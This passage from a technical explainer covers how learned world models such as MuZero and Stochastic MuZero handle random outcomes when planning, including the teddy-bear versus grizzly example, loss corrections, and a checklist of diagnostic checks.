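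The remedy depends on the cause. A longer window of inputs repaired the circle, and once the model had that window, training on longer runs added almost nothing. For the linear process, adding fresh noise of the right variance at each step turns the repeated mean into a sample of a possible future. The sample's squared error at 16 steps would be about 10.2, twice that of the mean, but it would vary as much as the real process does. Curved transitions need a model of the whole distribution. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) checks such a model during training by comparing the distribution predicted directly for a later time with the one that results from chaining single steps. Penalties against collapse don't help much here. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the eight-step error stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 when the weight of such a penalty was raised from 0.1 to 10.

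### Planning when the outcome is random

MuZero plans by running its model forward on its own vectors. As *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) sets out, the model computes

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ),

where s is the hidden state, a an action and r the predicted reward. Another network reads the value and the promising moves from each state. The function g returns one state for each action, even if the real outcome is random. This is enough for predicting averages. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that a deterministic model can match the expected value one step ahead in a random environment.

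*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how the failure starts. An agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability ½, and can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging gives a reward of 1 for the teddy bear and −0.5 for the grizzly, and running gives 0.

| What the agent does in the forest | Average reward |
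|---|---|
| Always hugs | 0.25 |
| Always runs | 0 |
| Looks, then hugs the teddy bear or runs from the grizzly | 0.5 |

A deterministic model can give its single "in the forest" state the correct value of 0.5. But a planner that searches one step further must choose the same action for both bears from that state, and the best value it can find is 0.25. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, the planner would choose that, although the forest is worth 0.5 to an agent that sees which bear it faces before acting.

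The planner can also be too optimistic, because the model learns from past behaviour. Suppose the agent used to hug 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzlies. Nine out of ten recorded hugs then involved a teddy bear, and a model that doesn't know which bear it was learns that hugging gives an average reward of 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.85. If staying at home gives 0.6, the planner chooses the forest, even though no agent can average more than 0.5 there. Rezende and colleagues include MuZero among the models that can make this error. They correct it by giving the model a quantity that the agent computes between seeing the bear and acting, which separates the effect of the hug from the agent's reason for choosing it.

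An agent that replans after every step will still run from a grizzly once it sees one. The harm is to earlier decisions, especially whether to spend steps gathering information. Chowdhury and colleagues describe two doors, each ten steps from the agent, one of them locked at random. Guessing takes 10 steps half the time and 18 the other half, or 14 on average. A switch two steps out of the way shows which door is open, so visiting it first brings the total to 12. A planner with one fixed sequence of actions counts that visit as two wasted steps, so it never goes to the switch.

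Stochastic MuZero lets its model represent several possible outcomes of an action by splitting each transition into two steps (Schrittwieser, 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). A deterministic step applies the action, and a random step then selects one of a list of learned chance outcomes. In training, an encoder assigns each real next observation to an outcome on the list, and the model learns to predict each outcome's probability. The search tree branches at the random steps, so the planner can choose a different action after each outcome.

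Stochastic MuZero learned to use one outcome in Go, which involves no chance, and 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It played Go as well as MuZero did. In backgammon it beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong conventional program that searches several million positions per move, while searching far fewer positions itself. It also did far better than MuZero at 2048, a sliding puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, reports that it averaged about 510,000 points. Guei's own program averaged 625,377, but its search uses the exact rules of the game, which Stochastic MuZero had to learn.

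The advantage depends on the implementation and the amount of training. In the benchmark *LightZero* (2023), Stochastic MuZero was only marginally better than MuZero at 2048, and its performance declined as the randomness increased. Replanning after every move probably limits the damage from many of the deterministic model's mistakes in this game.

Adding randomness to a value-trained model without changing its loss doesn't work. Voelcker and colleagues show that the MuZero loss then also penalizes the variance of the values that the model samples. For a model that returned the two bears correctly, with values of 1 and 0, this penalty would add 0.25 to the loss, but it would add nothing for a model that always returned a state worth 0.5. This is the variance suppression that Chen found for squared error. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from at least two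 samples and subtracting it. They note that the corrected loss still guarantees only the right average value, while planning needs the right value for each state, so they train the value function separately on real states. In their experiments, random models did better than deterministic ones in only some environments.

Branching can also be added to an existing model. Chowdhury and colleagues freeze a deterministic model and use the energy score to train a small sampler that turns each of its predictions into several possible ones. They train the sampler on 5,000 episodes the model has never seen, because the model's errors are too small on episodes it has memorised. The planner draws eight futures for each plan and sorts them into two groups by what the agent would observe. Each group can follow the main plan or an alternative, but futures that look alike must share a plan because the agent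 couldn't tell them apart. Across nine tasks with random and sometimes irreversible outcomes, this method had the highest average success rate.

### Checklist in order of cost

The checks in the table run from a few minutes of computation to building a test environment.

| Check | Sign of trouble | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Swap vectors between examples and recompute the loss for each word | The loss hardly rises | Hide some of the previous words during training |
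| Measure the distance from predictions to the nearest real embeddings | It is much larger than between real neighbours | Add a small squared-error term |
| Let the model read its own predictions for 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps | The error grows far beyond the one-step error | Give it a longer window of inputs, then sample instead of repeating the mean |
| Search directly for the best vector for a few ambiguous inputs | The loss stays well above the entropy of the alternatives | Predict several vectors, or train the decoder on ambiguous cases |
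| Train a small classifier on the frozen vectors for the next likely task | It does much worse than the same classifier on the input | Add that task to the loss |
| Run the planner in a small environment with two random outcomes and a way to look first | It never looks, even when looking pays | Add chance outcomes and branching plans |
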